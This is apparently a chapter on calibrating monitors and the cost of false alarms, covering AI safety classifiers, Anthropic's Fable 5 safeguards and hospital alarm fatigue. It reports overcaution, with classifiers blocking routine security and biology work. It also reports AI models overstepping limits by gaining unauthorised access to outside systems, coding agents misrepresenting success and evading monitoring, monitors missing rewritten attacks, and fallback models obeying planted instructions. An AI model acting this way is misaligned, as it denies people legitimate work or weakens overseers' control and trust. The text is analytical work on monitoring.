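Suppose 100 of 10 million exchanges with a chatbot are harmful. A monitor catches 90 percent of them and has a false-alarm rate of 0.05 percent, about the share of traffic that Anthropic's production system refused. It raises 90 correct alarms and about 5,000 false ones, so only about 1.8 percent of its alarms are correct.

Catching more harmful exchanges would hardly change the share of alarms that are correct. If the monitor caught all 100, that share would be 2 percent. Halving the false-alarm rate instead would raise it to 3.5 percent. For half the alarms to be correct, the monitor could flag only about one in 110,000 harmless exchanges.

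Anthropic met the same problem when it searched its own records. Its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests, and the company was looking for other cases. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of about 481 million transcripts, or 1.9 percent. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as severe, which is one incident per 2.3 million flagged transcripts.

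Alarms are much more likely to be right when the misbehaviour is common. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software. In about 2 percent, the agent seriously misrepresented its success, and a similar share contained severe attempts to evade monitoring. If 2 percent of cases were bad, a monitor with the same error rates as in the chatbot example would be right in 97 percent of its alarms.

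### How alarms add up over a long task

A monitor may check every action an agent takes, and each check can raise a false alarm. If each step of a harmless task has a 5 percent chance of triggering a false alarm, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 percent, over ten steps and 64 percent over 20. To keep the rate for a ten-step task at 5 percent, the designer would have to lower the rate per step to about 0.5 percent.

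Real steps are rarely independent. If a monitor raises an alarm at 5 percent of steps, the share of ten-step tasks with at least one alarm can be anywhere from 5 to 50 percent. It is 5 percent when every alarm comes from an odd phrase in the task that triggers the monitor at all ten steps, and 50 percent when no task has more than one alarm. The designer can't tell from the per-step rate alone where in that range a monitor lies.

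The solution is to calibrate on whole tasks. The designer records the highest score in each harmless task and sets the threshold using those maxima. A ten-step task then provides one calibration case rather than ten, so this takes more data. (An e-process, described earlier for learned barrier certificates, also limits false alarms over a whole run.)

### How many cases a guarantee needs

Suppose a designer wants the monitor to flag at most 5 percent of harmless cases, and sets the threshold at the highest score among n harmless calibration cases. The threshold is too low only if all n cases scored below the top 5 percent of harmless scores. If the cases are independent, this has probability 0.95ⁿ. That is 5.1 percent for 58 cases and 4.8 percent for 59, so 59 cases are enough for 95 percent confidence.

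For a maximum error rate α, the same reasoning gives

n ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − α),

which is roughly 3/α when α is small.

| Highest error rate to certify | Independent cases needed, with no errors |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.05% | 5,990 |

These are minimums, and a monitor that just meets them will probably have a higher threshold than it needs. With 100 harmless cases and a 5 percent budget, the designer can set the threshold at the second-highest score, so that one calibration case triggers an alarm. With 372 cases, the designer can use the twelfth-highest score, so that 11 cases (3 percent) trigger alarms. Extra data therefore lets the designer lower the threshold and catch more failures under the same guarantee.

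The formula also works for misses, with failures as the calibration cases. Certifying a miss rate below 1 percent takes 299 independent failures if the monitor catches every one, or 473 if it misses one.

A popular chatbot produces 6,000 harmless exchanges very quickly, but at one failure per 100,000 exchanges, it would need about 30 million exchanges to produce 299 failures. Somebody would also have to find those failures without using the monitor under test, because a search that relied on its alarms would leave out every failure the monitor missed.

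Testers can write harmful requests themselves, as they did for most of the probes described earlier, but the certified miss rate then applies only to requests like theirs. The requests must also be independent, because 299 rewordings of one attack provide little more evidence than the original. A barrier-certificate proof needs no examples of failure, so it can cover failures that have never happened.

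The four incidents that Anthropic found again in its wider search are too few to establish a high catch rate. Even if they had been a random, independent sample of all such incidents, catching four out of four would only support a catch rate of at least 47 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The actual evidence is weaker, because all four came from tests built by the same outside partner and the company already knew about them when it started the search.

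### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control sets thresholds and can work with fewer cases because its guarantee is weaker. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a monitor that scores a language model's output step by step. A low score means danger, and the alarm goes off at the first step where the score falls below a threshold λ, which is the same for every step.

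To limit the miss rate to α, the designer takes n calibration failures and counts how many of them the monitor would miss at each possible threshold. Raising λ makes this monitor stricter, so the number of misses, m, can only fall or stay the same. The designer picks the lowest λ for which

(m + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 counts the next failure as a miss. With 199 calibration failures and a 5 percent limit, the monitor may miss up to nine. With 19 failures it may miss none, since 1/20 is exactly 5 percent. With 18, even zero misses gives 1/19, or 5.3 percent, so the only valid choice is to flag everything. This is why Ray's AI judges blocked every instruction.

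The method can also limit the average of a loss that varies in size, such as the number of harmful sentences a user sees before the alarm. The loss must never increase when the monitor becomes stricter.

It needs 19 cases for a 5 percent limit, compared with 59 under the earlier formula, because its guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have drawn. Some sets give a threshold with a true error rate above 5 percent, but others give lower rates that keep the average within the limit. If the designer sets the threshold at the most extreme of 19 scores, the chance that its true error rate exceeds 5 percent is 0.95¹⁹, or 38 percent. With 59 scores, that chance is just under 5 percent.

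A company that calibrates once and then uses the same threshold for months will care about how that particular threshold performs. Ruan and colleagues tried the conformal version for stopping doomed agent runs. It saved more computation but could miss its target when calibration data was scarce, so they used the stricter bound.

### When future cases differ from the calibration cases

Both guarantees assume that future cases resemble the calibration cases. Conformal risk control requires them to be exchangeable, and the stricter bound requires them to be independent draws from the same distribution. If a monitor has a certified miss rate of 5 percent and a tenth of future failures are of a new kind that it never catches, the true miss rate is 0.9 × 5 + 10 = 14.5 percent. Collecting more cases of the old kinds would reduce the uncertainty in the 5 percent figure but would not account for the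 new failures.

An attacker can cause a much larger shift by searching for whatever the monitor misses. For instance, the rolling attention probe for Gemini missed rewritten attacks about five times as often as short ones. A miss-rate bound calibrated on the short attacks would have been correct for those attacks but would have guaranteed nothing about the rewritten ones. This problem affects false-alarm bounds less, since attackers don't usually write the harmless traffic.

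The monitored system may change too. Developers commonly monitor an AI agent with another AI model that reads the agent's actions and the reasoning it writes while planning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening in the institute's tests of new models. A catch rate measured on an older agent may therefore overstate the rate for its successor.

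### An audit of four settings

In October 2026, Gao audited how well probes work once somebody has to fix a threshold. For each monitor, Gao used calibration data to set thresholds with 95 percent confidence for false-alarm budgets of 5 and 10 percent, then tested them on other cases. The monitors had to do one of the following:

- detect messages where a mistake could cause serious harm
- predict whether a language model would refuse a request
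- predict whether an agent would obey malicious instructions planted in the output of a tool it used
- predict whether an agent using a web browser would fail at its task

Some monitors combined a probe with a separate model that used only the visible text.

| Task and monitor | AUROC | Harmless calibration cases | Caught at 5% budget | Caught at 10% budget | Actual false alarms at 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
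| High-stakes messages, probe and text | 0.957 | 69 | 64.2% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
| Refusals, probe and text | 0.935 | 372 | 71.9% | 78.2% | 9.1% |
| Planted instructions, probe on last token | 0.803 | 100 | 5.3% | 52.6% | 18.7% |
| Planted instructions, probe on average of all tokens | 0.922 | 100 | 0% | 10.5% | 0% |
| Browser tasks, probe on last token | 0.874 | 23 | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold |

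The best monitor for high-stakes messages had an AUROC of 0.957 but missed more than a third of them at the 5 percent false-alarm budget. Gao had only 69 harmless calibration cases and had to set the threshold at the highest score among them. The monitor flagged just 0.7 percent of harmless test messages at that threshold, so more calibration data might have allowed a lower one. The probe was still useful, because the text-only monitor caught just 37.7 percent of high-stakes messages.

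Lack of data was a smaller problem for predicting refusals. When Gao set the probe's threshold at 5 percent of the calibration cases, with no allowance for chance, the probe still caught only 74.8 percent. The scores of refused and accepted requests overlapped too much for any strict threshold to do much better.

The results were worst for planted instructions. At the 5 percent budget, the probe that averaged over all tokens caught none of 38 unsafe cases, as mentioned earlier. A monitor with a true catch rate above 7.6 percent would have less than a 5 percent chance of catching none. Part of the gap between the AUROC and the catch rate arises because the AUROC compares single attempts, while Gao counted cases of up to ten attempts at the same task. A false alarm on any harmless attempt counted against the budget, so the threshold had to be higher than it would be for single attempts.

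The last-token probe caught over half of these cases at the 10 percent budget, but it also flagged 14 of 75 harmless ones (18.7 percent). If the test cases had come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2 percent. The two sets must have differed, even though they came from the same benchmark and Gao had changed neither the probe nor the threshold.

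False alarms were also uneven. At the 5 percent budget, the text-only monitor flagged 2.7 percent of harmless cases overall, but 14.3 percent of those involving the messaging service Slack. Even when the overall rate stays within its bound, a particular group of users can have a much higher one.

For the browser agent, Gao had 23 independent harmless cases, six fewer than even a 10 percent false-alarm budget requires. The procedure then sets the threshold so high that the monitor never raises an alarm, which keeps the false-alarm rate at zero but makes the monitor useless. This happens when a designer certifies only false alarms and has too little data. Ray's judges also lacked data, but they blocked everything because Ray was certifying misses.

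Gao's audit can't establish how often probes fail in practice, because the four tasks are not a representative sample. Both agent tests used one Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the best current models. The test of planted instructions used only one type of attack and had 38 unsafe cases, below the minimum of 40 Gao set in advance.

The ten-attempt cases suit a system that retries its tasks, but they are a harsh test for one that runs each task once. When Gao recalculated the results with one attempt per case, the text-only monitor caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases at the 5 percent budget, compared with 2 of 38 with ten attempts. These counts are too small to predict how the monitor would do in ordinary use.

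### What outsiders can learn about a deployed monitor

Gao could measure these error rates because the test cases had known outcomes. People outside an AI company seldom have such cases for the company's monitors. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company would probably mitigate catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions. An appendix describes how Anthropic monitors internal use of its models and evaluates that monitoring.

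In October 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published an outside assessment of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They could judge Anthropic's reasoning and its account of the evidence, but could not run the monitors on failures of their own choosing. Anthropic could veto the review or redact parts of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

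The review therefore does not independently measure how many failures the monitors catch. Jurkovic and colleagues took on the review before Anthropic published its update on independent evaluators, and they did not have the level of access it describes. They expect different terms for future reviews.

A measured catch rate leaves out failures that the monitor never checks. If a monitor catches 99 percent of the failures it checks but checks only 90 percent of them, its overall catch rate is 89 percent. Anthropic's first search for the cybersecurity incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents. The search missed another set of transcripts with internet access, which the company discovered only while gathering material to share with METR. That set contained the fourth incident, from January.

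In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts Anthropic's assurance that it would notice serious misbehaviour, because the company found the first three incidents only in a retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI.

*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes putting independent evaluators inside AI companies to test separate claims, including that monitors cover every internal use of the models, would detect a rogue deployment, and are themselves trustworthy. OpenAI has agreed to a first pilot. The evaluators could look for gaps in coverage and test whether the monitors catch staged failures. To certify a miss rate below 1 percent, they would still need 299 independent staged failures with none missed, and that bound would apply to real failures only if these resembled the staged ones.

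## What false alarms cost users and providers of AI models

Outsiders rarely learn how many failures an AI company's monitors miss, but customers notice when a monitor blocks harmless work. In June 2026 Anthropic released the model Claude Fable 5, knowing that its safety classifiers would often block harmless work. The company explained why it accepted these false alarms, then reduced them in stages over the next five months.

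### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2

Fable 5 came out on 9 June alongside Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, which only vetted organisations could use. Fable's classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to train a competing model on Fable's answers. A flagged request went to Claude Opus 4.8, an older, weaker model, and the user saw a notice.

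According to Anthropic, this happened in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. The company had set the classifiers cautiously so that it could release the model quickly, and it sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. The 5 percent figure isn't directly comparable to the 0.05 percent of traffic that Anthropic's production cascade refused, because one session can contain many exchanges.

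Three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to both models. It had learned that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

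In August, Anthropic reduced biology fallbacks by about 85 percent (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). It had consulted experts, rewritten the rules for what the classifier should block, and retrained the classifier on new data. Far fewer questions about symptoms, lab results and basic biology then triggered a fallback. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered one, but they now went to the newer Opus 5.

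Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, partly in response to customer feedback, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026). The company said the new version cut cybersecurity false positives by 60 percent, ITPro reported in *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’*. Fable 5.2 followed in November and blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than 5.1 in early tests, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60 percent and biology blocks by about 40 percent. If Fable 5.1 blocked biology requests as often as Fable 5 did after the August update, Fable 5.2 blocked them at about 9 percent of Fable 5's launch rate (0.15 × 0.6).

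A drop in blocks doesn't prove that a classifier has improved, because raising its threshold would also reduce them. Anthropic says the safeguards in 5.2 are as robust as those in 5.1. To check that, outsiders would need to know how often each version misses the same attacks.

### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it knows are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. Suppose a classifier blocks any request it estimates is more than 2 percent likely to be harmful. If its estimates are accurate, about 49 out of 50 requests just above that threshold are harmless. A threshold of 50 percent would let all 50 through, including the harmful one.

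Anthropic can't calculate the right width for its margin because nobody knows how far a cleverly worded request can lower a classifier's score. An emergency brake that allows for wet roads also has a margin, but its designer can use the grip of wet asphalt to calculate how early the car must brake.

The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic argues that many jailbreaks unblock only a narrow behaviour, which is likely to be harmless if the margin is wide. It considers the Amazon researchers' technique one of these. Every other model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

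That supports Anthropic's view that the margin worked. But it also means that the July classifier caused extra false alarms for programmers to block something that weaker models could still do. The main benefit may have been political, since the company developed the classifier with the government while the export controls were in force.

Anthropic widened the margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at cybersecurity, yet reported fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch. False positives can fall despite a wider margin if the new classifier is better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. Fable 5.1's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

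Anthropic's count of false positives also leaves out some false alarms, because it includes only uses that the classifier is not intended to block. Suppose the classifier blocks a vaccine researcher's virology question that would have been harmless to answer. This false alarm is not counted, because the classifier is intended to block virology questions. The published reductions are therefore a poor measure of how much false alarms hinder professional biologists.

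### Why Anthropic accepted so many false alarms

Anthropic's argument starts from the harm a missed detection could cause. The company says Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. It also cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

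Dangerous work can also look like medicine. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. They developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure drop sharply. A sophisticated attacker can describe a weapons project in the same terms, so a classifier that allows all plausible medical research would miss some attackers.

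Anthropic also says that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months. During an eight-week delay, every session would have run on Opus 4.8 or another existing model. With the early release, fewer than 5 percent of sessions involved a fallback to Opus 4.8, and the rest got the better model straight away. For most users, releasing early was much better than waiting, even with a fairly high false-alarm rate.

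This comparison assumes that the classifiers were strong enough to keep the risk of misuse low during those weeks. Outside testers were offered rewards for finding flaws, and in over 1,000 hours they found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. However, the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief period of testing.

The argument is also weaker for people who work in a blocked field. *Claude Fable 5*, a blog post by the security company CovertSwarm, points out that an average fallback rate of 5 percent is barely noticeable to a general office worker but covers most of what a security worker does. For example, if 4 percent of sessions concern security or biology and all of those fall back, along with 1 percent of the rest, the average is just under 5 percent. Security workers and biologists would then gain almost nothing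 from the early release.

### Objections from researchers and engineers

Several security researchers said the classifiers reacted to the subject of a request rather than to any danger in it. According to SC Media, Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force, wrote that Fable rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, said asking for secure code was enough to trigger the safeguards.

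Rob T. Lee is chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. He told the trade publication CSO, in an article reposted on longform.social, that Fable 5 sent his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics to Opus 4.8. These tasks help organisations under attack. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* says that Mike Famulare, who studies infectious diseases at the Institute for Disease Modeling, reported fallbacks in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

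These reports describe the first days after the launch and can't establish how often false alarms occur. But complaints continued after the November update. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in his own product. It found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, but the safeguards then stopped the work. He switched to GLM 5.3, an open-weight model (one anyone can download and run), which confirmed the flaw, helped him fix it and checked the result.

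He argues that safeguards like these make the world less safe, because criminals can use open-weight models with their refusals removed, while defenders who follow the rules lose time. This is convincing for his one-line fix, which a freely available model could make. It is less convincing for tasks that only the most capable models can do, because blocking those also hinders attackers. A monitor that could distinguish these two kinds of task would avoid many false alarms at little risk.

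Suiche, one of the critics, thought it more acceptable to block too much at first and relax the rules later than to start out too loose, according to 凤凰网's *网络安全研究人员质疑Anthropic Fable安全护栏过于严格* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute.

### Refusal, weaker answer or delay

The harm from a false alarm depends on the fallback. Suppose users bring a model 1,000 harmless tasks, each of which would take half an hour by hand, and the monitor flags 50. The monitor could refuse the flagged tasks, pass them to a model that fails 10 percentage points more often, or run another check that takes 20 seconds and then let the original model answer.

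| Fallback | Average loss per false alarm | Loss from 50 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, and the user does the task by hand | 30 minutes | 25 hours |
| Weaker model, and the user redoes failed tasks | 3 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| Delay for a second check | 20 seconds | 17 minutes |

With these numbers, a monitor that falls back to the weaker model can raise ten times as many false alarms as one that refuses, for the same total loss. The calculation assumes that users notice when the weaker model fails. If they don't, a wrong answer may cause a greater loss than a refusal.

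*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports a similar difference in Fable 5's results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. In tests by the company Vals AI, the combined score was 93.18 percent when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable refused, and 55.56 percent when refusals counted as failures.

If Fable would have done at least as well as Opus on those questions, refusing them lowered the score by at least 37.6 points. Sending them to Opus lowered it by at most 6.8 points, because a perfect score would have been only 6.8 points higher.

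When a request is flagged, Anthropic's apps switch to the weaker model by default. The API, which developers use to build Claude into their own programs, refuses the request by default, and developers have to set up any fallback themselves. A false alarm can therefore be far more disruptive for an API customer than for someone using the app.

### Fallbacks in the middle of a task

A fallback can last much longer than the request that caused it. In the app, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Switching back may trigger the same alarm, because the original request is still part of the conversation. On the API, the conversation stays on the fallback model for about an hour, which avoids paying for repeated refusals.

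In the example above, a false alarm with the weaker model wasted three minutes on average. If the conversation continues with ten more such tasks on the same model, the total rises to 33 minutes, slightly more than a single refusal wastes.

Agents are especially prone to false alarms because the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text the user never wrote can trigger a block. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard any partial output if a refusal interrupts an answer. It also says that the system returns the refusal if the fallback model is too busy to take over. A program that can't handle a refusal may then fail, even if it has a fallback.

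The evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. It passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it completed alone, and 17.6 percent of those where the safeguards brought in Opus 4.8. The two groups contained different tasks, so the safeguards may not have caused the whole difference.

Anthropic's results for version 5.1 compare the same model under two sets of safeguards. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) highlights the scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks in areas such as physics simulation, formal proofs and graphics-chip performance. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8, a difference of three or four tasks. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so chance could account for some of the gap. But Anthropic attributes the gap to the cybersecurity safeguards, even though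 the benchmark isn't about cybersecurity.

### When the fallback is easier to attack

Unlike the fallback in the Simplex architecture, Opus 4.8 has not been proven safe. Anthropic chose it because it is less capable of causing serious harm, but it is also easier to manipulate.

Anthropic ran its attack tests on Fable 5.1 with the production safeguards on. In one series, according to paddo, 64 percent of requests went to a fallback model. All the successful attacks came through those requests, and none came through the 2,826 that Fable itself answered. In a test where the model operated a computer, 21 of 29 successful attacks involved a fallback.

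These figures don't prove that Fable would have resisted the attacks that got through. The classifiers divert the most suspicious requests, so the fallback probably faced the harder attacks. On another benchmark, using the fallback did no harm. Still, Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks was slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the weaker models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused.

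A false alarm can reduce safety as well as usefulness. If a classifier mistakes harmless programming for an attack, the weaker model takes over from Fable and may then read a web page and follow malicious instructions that Fable would have ignored.

### Benchmark scores that mix two models

Fallbacks also make it harder for customers to find out what they are buying. When the testing company Artificial Analysis ran its Intelligence Index, Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8 percent of the tasks, mostly science questions. The company included Opus's answers in Fable's results, so Fable's first-place score of 64.9 reflects a mixture of the two models.

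An overall score can almost completely hide the effect of false alarms. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable's score on the Vals Index only from 75.14 to 74.92 percent, but moved Fable from second place to 94th on GPQA Diamond. The GPQA drop would matter to a university chemistry department choosing a model, even though a bank could ignore it.

Test results can also become outdated even if the model doesn't change. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an independent test using harmless academic questions, notes that Anthropic could adjust the classifier on its servers at any time.

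Anthropic keeps all prompts and answers from Fable for 30 days to help it detect attacks and reduce false positives. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation on Fable because this retention would have exposed its private questions.

### Charges and identity checks

As of September 2026, Anthropic charges for requests it blocks before the model has produced any output if the block is for biology, frontier AI development or attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Blocks for cybersecurity are free at that stage. If a block comes partway through an answer, the customer pays for the input and the output so far, whatever the category. If another model takes over, the customer also pays for its answer, though Anthropic gives a credit towards the cost of processing the conversation again.

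The company says the charges are meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to bypass its safeguards, and that it chose categories with few false positives. But the charge depends on the length of the text, not on how suspicious it is. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, an attacker who tries 1,000 prompts of 400 tokens each pays $4 for the refusals. A biologist with a 200,000-token conversation pays $2 for a single refusal, assuming no discount for text stored from earlier requests.

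False alarms cost Anthropic money too. It runs its classifiers on cybersecurity requests that it then blocks without charging the user, and it may lose customers such as the engineer who switched to GLM. In the month before Fable 5's launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on cybersecurity safeguards.

Professionals can ask for fewer restrictions by verifying who they are and what they do. Anthropic runs verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and had expanded both by November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. Verification can remove many false alarms without loosening restrictions for everyone, because it uses evidence about the person that a classifier can't get from a single request.

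It also adds work and delay. The engineer who switched to GLM objected to waiting several business days, sending an identity document and giving up any exemption from data retention, with no assurance of approval. That may be reasonable as a one-off for a company that does security work every day, but for someone with a one-line fix the process takes far longer than the repair.

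## What false alarms cost when people must respond

A chatbot's classifier can block a request automatically, but many other monitors can only alert a person, who has to notice the alarm, believe it and act in time. If most alarms are false, people may respond late, stop responding or switch the monitor off, and failures can then happen even if the monitor detected them.

The share of failures that the whole system catches is

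monitor's catch rate × share of its correct alarms that people act on in time.

If a monitor detects every failure but staff act in time on only 60 percent of its correct alarms, the system catches 60 percent of failures. If a monitor detects only 90 percent of failures but raises so few false alarms that staff act in time on 95 percent of the correct ones, the system catches about 86 percent. A proof of soundness covers the share of failures the monitor detects, but not how often staff act on its alarms in time.

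### Alarms in intensive care

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*). The 461 patients' monitors raised 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 per occupied bed per day. If a nurse spent half a minute on each audible alarm, they would take about an hour and a half per patient every day.

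Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and found that 88.8 percent were false. One patient accounted for 5,725 of the alarms, but even if all of those were false, so were about 80 percent of the other patients' alarms.

Few of the correct alarms required treatment either. The monitors raised 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can be fatal, and 502 were correct. Of these, 334 came from one patient whose implanted device ended every episode. Only 12 of the other 168 episodes lasted 30 seconds, when guidelines recommend drug treatment. All 12 were life-threatening, and nurses had to pick them out from thousands of other ventricular tachycardia alarms.

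Some of the false alarms occurred because monitors didn't use data they already had. The electrodes on a patient's body provide seven views, called leads, of the heart's electrical activity. In the patient with 5,725 alarms, the heartbeats were faint in six leads but clear in the seventh, so the monitor undercounted them. Movements such as brushing teeth can also produce what looks like a lethal rhythm in six leads while the seventh shows a normal heartbeat. Drew and colleagues recommend that monitors use all the available leads. This would take slightly more computation per decision, but nurses would have fewer false alarms to check.

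Other alarms came from poorly chosen thresholds. One patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats per minute, just above the hospital's limit of 130, and the monitor also kept sounding for an irregular rhythm that staff already knew about. It raised 211 alarms an hour for six days. A nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and silenced the repeated rhythm alarms. The hospital had also turned on the sound for one type of alarm that the manufacturer had left silent. That alarm, for a rhythm that needs no treatment, sounded 4,361 times, and 95 percent of those alarms were false.

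The cardiac unit also monitored patients for signs of reduced blood flow to the heart, which matter if they last at least a minute. Of the 6,196 alarms for these signs, 91 percent ended sooner. Waiting a minute before sounding the alarm would have prevented those, but staff would have learned about the real ones a minute later.

### Do staff miss real alarms?

In 2010, a hospital patient's monitor raised several low-heart-rate alarms before a cardiac arrest, but no staff on the unit recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue, in which constant alarms desensitise staff, had contributed to the patient's death. The San Francisco study counted alarms, not responses, so it can't show how often this happens.

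Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues measured how quickly staff confirmed 396,011 alarms in three Swedish hospitals (*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, 2025). The median time was 11 seconds for high-severity alarms and 132 seconds for low-severity ones. Staff took one second longer to confirm high-severity alarms for every 128 extra alarms per hour, and one second longer to confirm low-severity alarms for every 4.8 extra.

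The two busier hospitals had an alarm every 30 seconds on average, and the rural one every two minutes. That difference of 90 alarms an hour would add less than a second to the median response to a high-severity alarm and about 19 seconds to the median response to a minor one. So staff seem to cope with a heavy load mainly by putting off minor alarms. But medians don't show the slowest responses, and staff took more than 33 seconds to respond to a quarter of high-severity alarms. The link between alarm load and response time may also have another cause, since hours with many alarms tend to have many sick patients, who keep staff busier anyway.

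*Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a review of hospitals' attempts to reduce alarms, describes a US study in which staff adjusted the limits for heart rate and breathing rate by 15 percent. Alarms that needed no action fell by 43 percent, with no reported loss of safety. This is encouraging, but a small study could easily overlook a rise in missed emergencies. In San Francisco, the 12 life-threatening episodes involved only six patients in a month across 77 beds, so a trial in one unit might include only one or two such patients.

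A randomised trial gives stronger evidence about a different device, an alarm that sounds when a patient at risk of falling gets up. According to *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, wards that used these alarms heavily could cut back without a meaningful increase in falls. The trial could not establish whether removing the alarms altogether was equally safe, or whether they prevented falls at all. Patients on wards that stopped using them reported fewer disturbances from alarms but did not rate their sleep as better overall. The case for fewer alarms therefore rests more on saving work without apparent harm than on improving patients' health.

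### When reviewers have half the time they need

Suppose a company's monitor raises 5,000 alarms a day and a person takes three minutes to review each one. The reviews take 250 hours a day, which is full-time work for about 31 people on eight-hour shifts. If 100 real failures occur each day and the monitor catches 90 of them, 90 of the 5,000 alarms are correct.

If the company pays for only 125 hours, its reviewers can handle 2,500 alarms a day. The result depends on which ones they choose:

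- *Oldest first.* The backlog grows by 2,500 alarms a day. An alarm from day 10 gets its review on day 20, and one from day 30 on day 60. The reviewers eventually see every alarm, but soon they see none in time to prevent harm.
- *A random half.* The reviewers see their alarms on the same day and find about 45 of the 90 failures. Nobody ever looks at the rest.
- *All of them, in half the time.* This beats the random half only if reviewers who spend 90 seconds on each alarm still recognise more than half of the real failures.
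- *Highest scores first.* If the 2,500 highest-scoring alarms include 80 of the 90 failures, the reviewers can find 80.

Reviewing only the highest scores has the same effect as raising the threshold until the monitor produces 2,500 alarms. When the number of reviewers is fixed, this can make the system safer even though the monitor misses more failures. The monitor's catch rate falls from 90 to 80 percent, but the company catches 80 percent of failures instead of the 45 percent it would catch by reviewing alarms at random.

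Even 250 hours a day would not be enough in practice, because alarms arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. For one reviewer, with random arrivals and widely varying review times, a standard formula gives

average wait = review time × u / (1 − u),

where u is the share of the reviewer's time that the work takes up. With three-minute reviews, the average wait is 12 minutes at 80 percent, 57 minutes at 95 percent and about five hours at 99 percent. A team that shares one queue has shorter waits, but it too needs spare time. A company that needs quick responses should therefore choose a threshold that leaves its reviewers idle for part of the day.

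### Why fighter jets pull up at the last moment

The F-16's Auto GCAS avoids this problem because it pulls the aircraft up without waiting for the pilot to respond. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the F-16 previously had six manual warning systems, which relied on the pilot to respond, and that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. The warnings often came too early, so pilots ignored them or switched the systems off. False alarms were only part of the trouble, because the warnings also could not help pilots who had passed out.

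Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* explains what each of the system's three ranked priorities requires:

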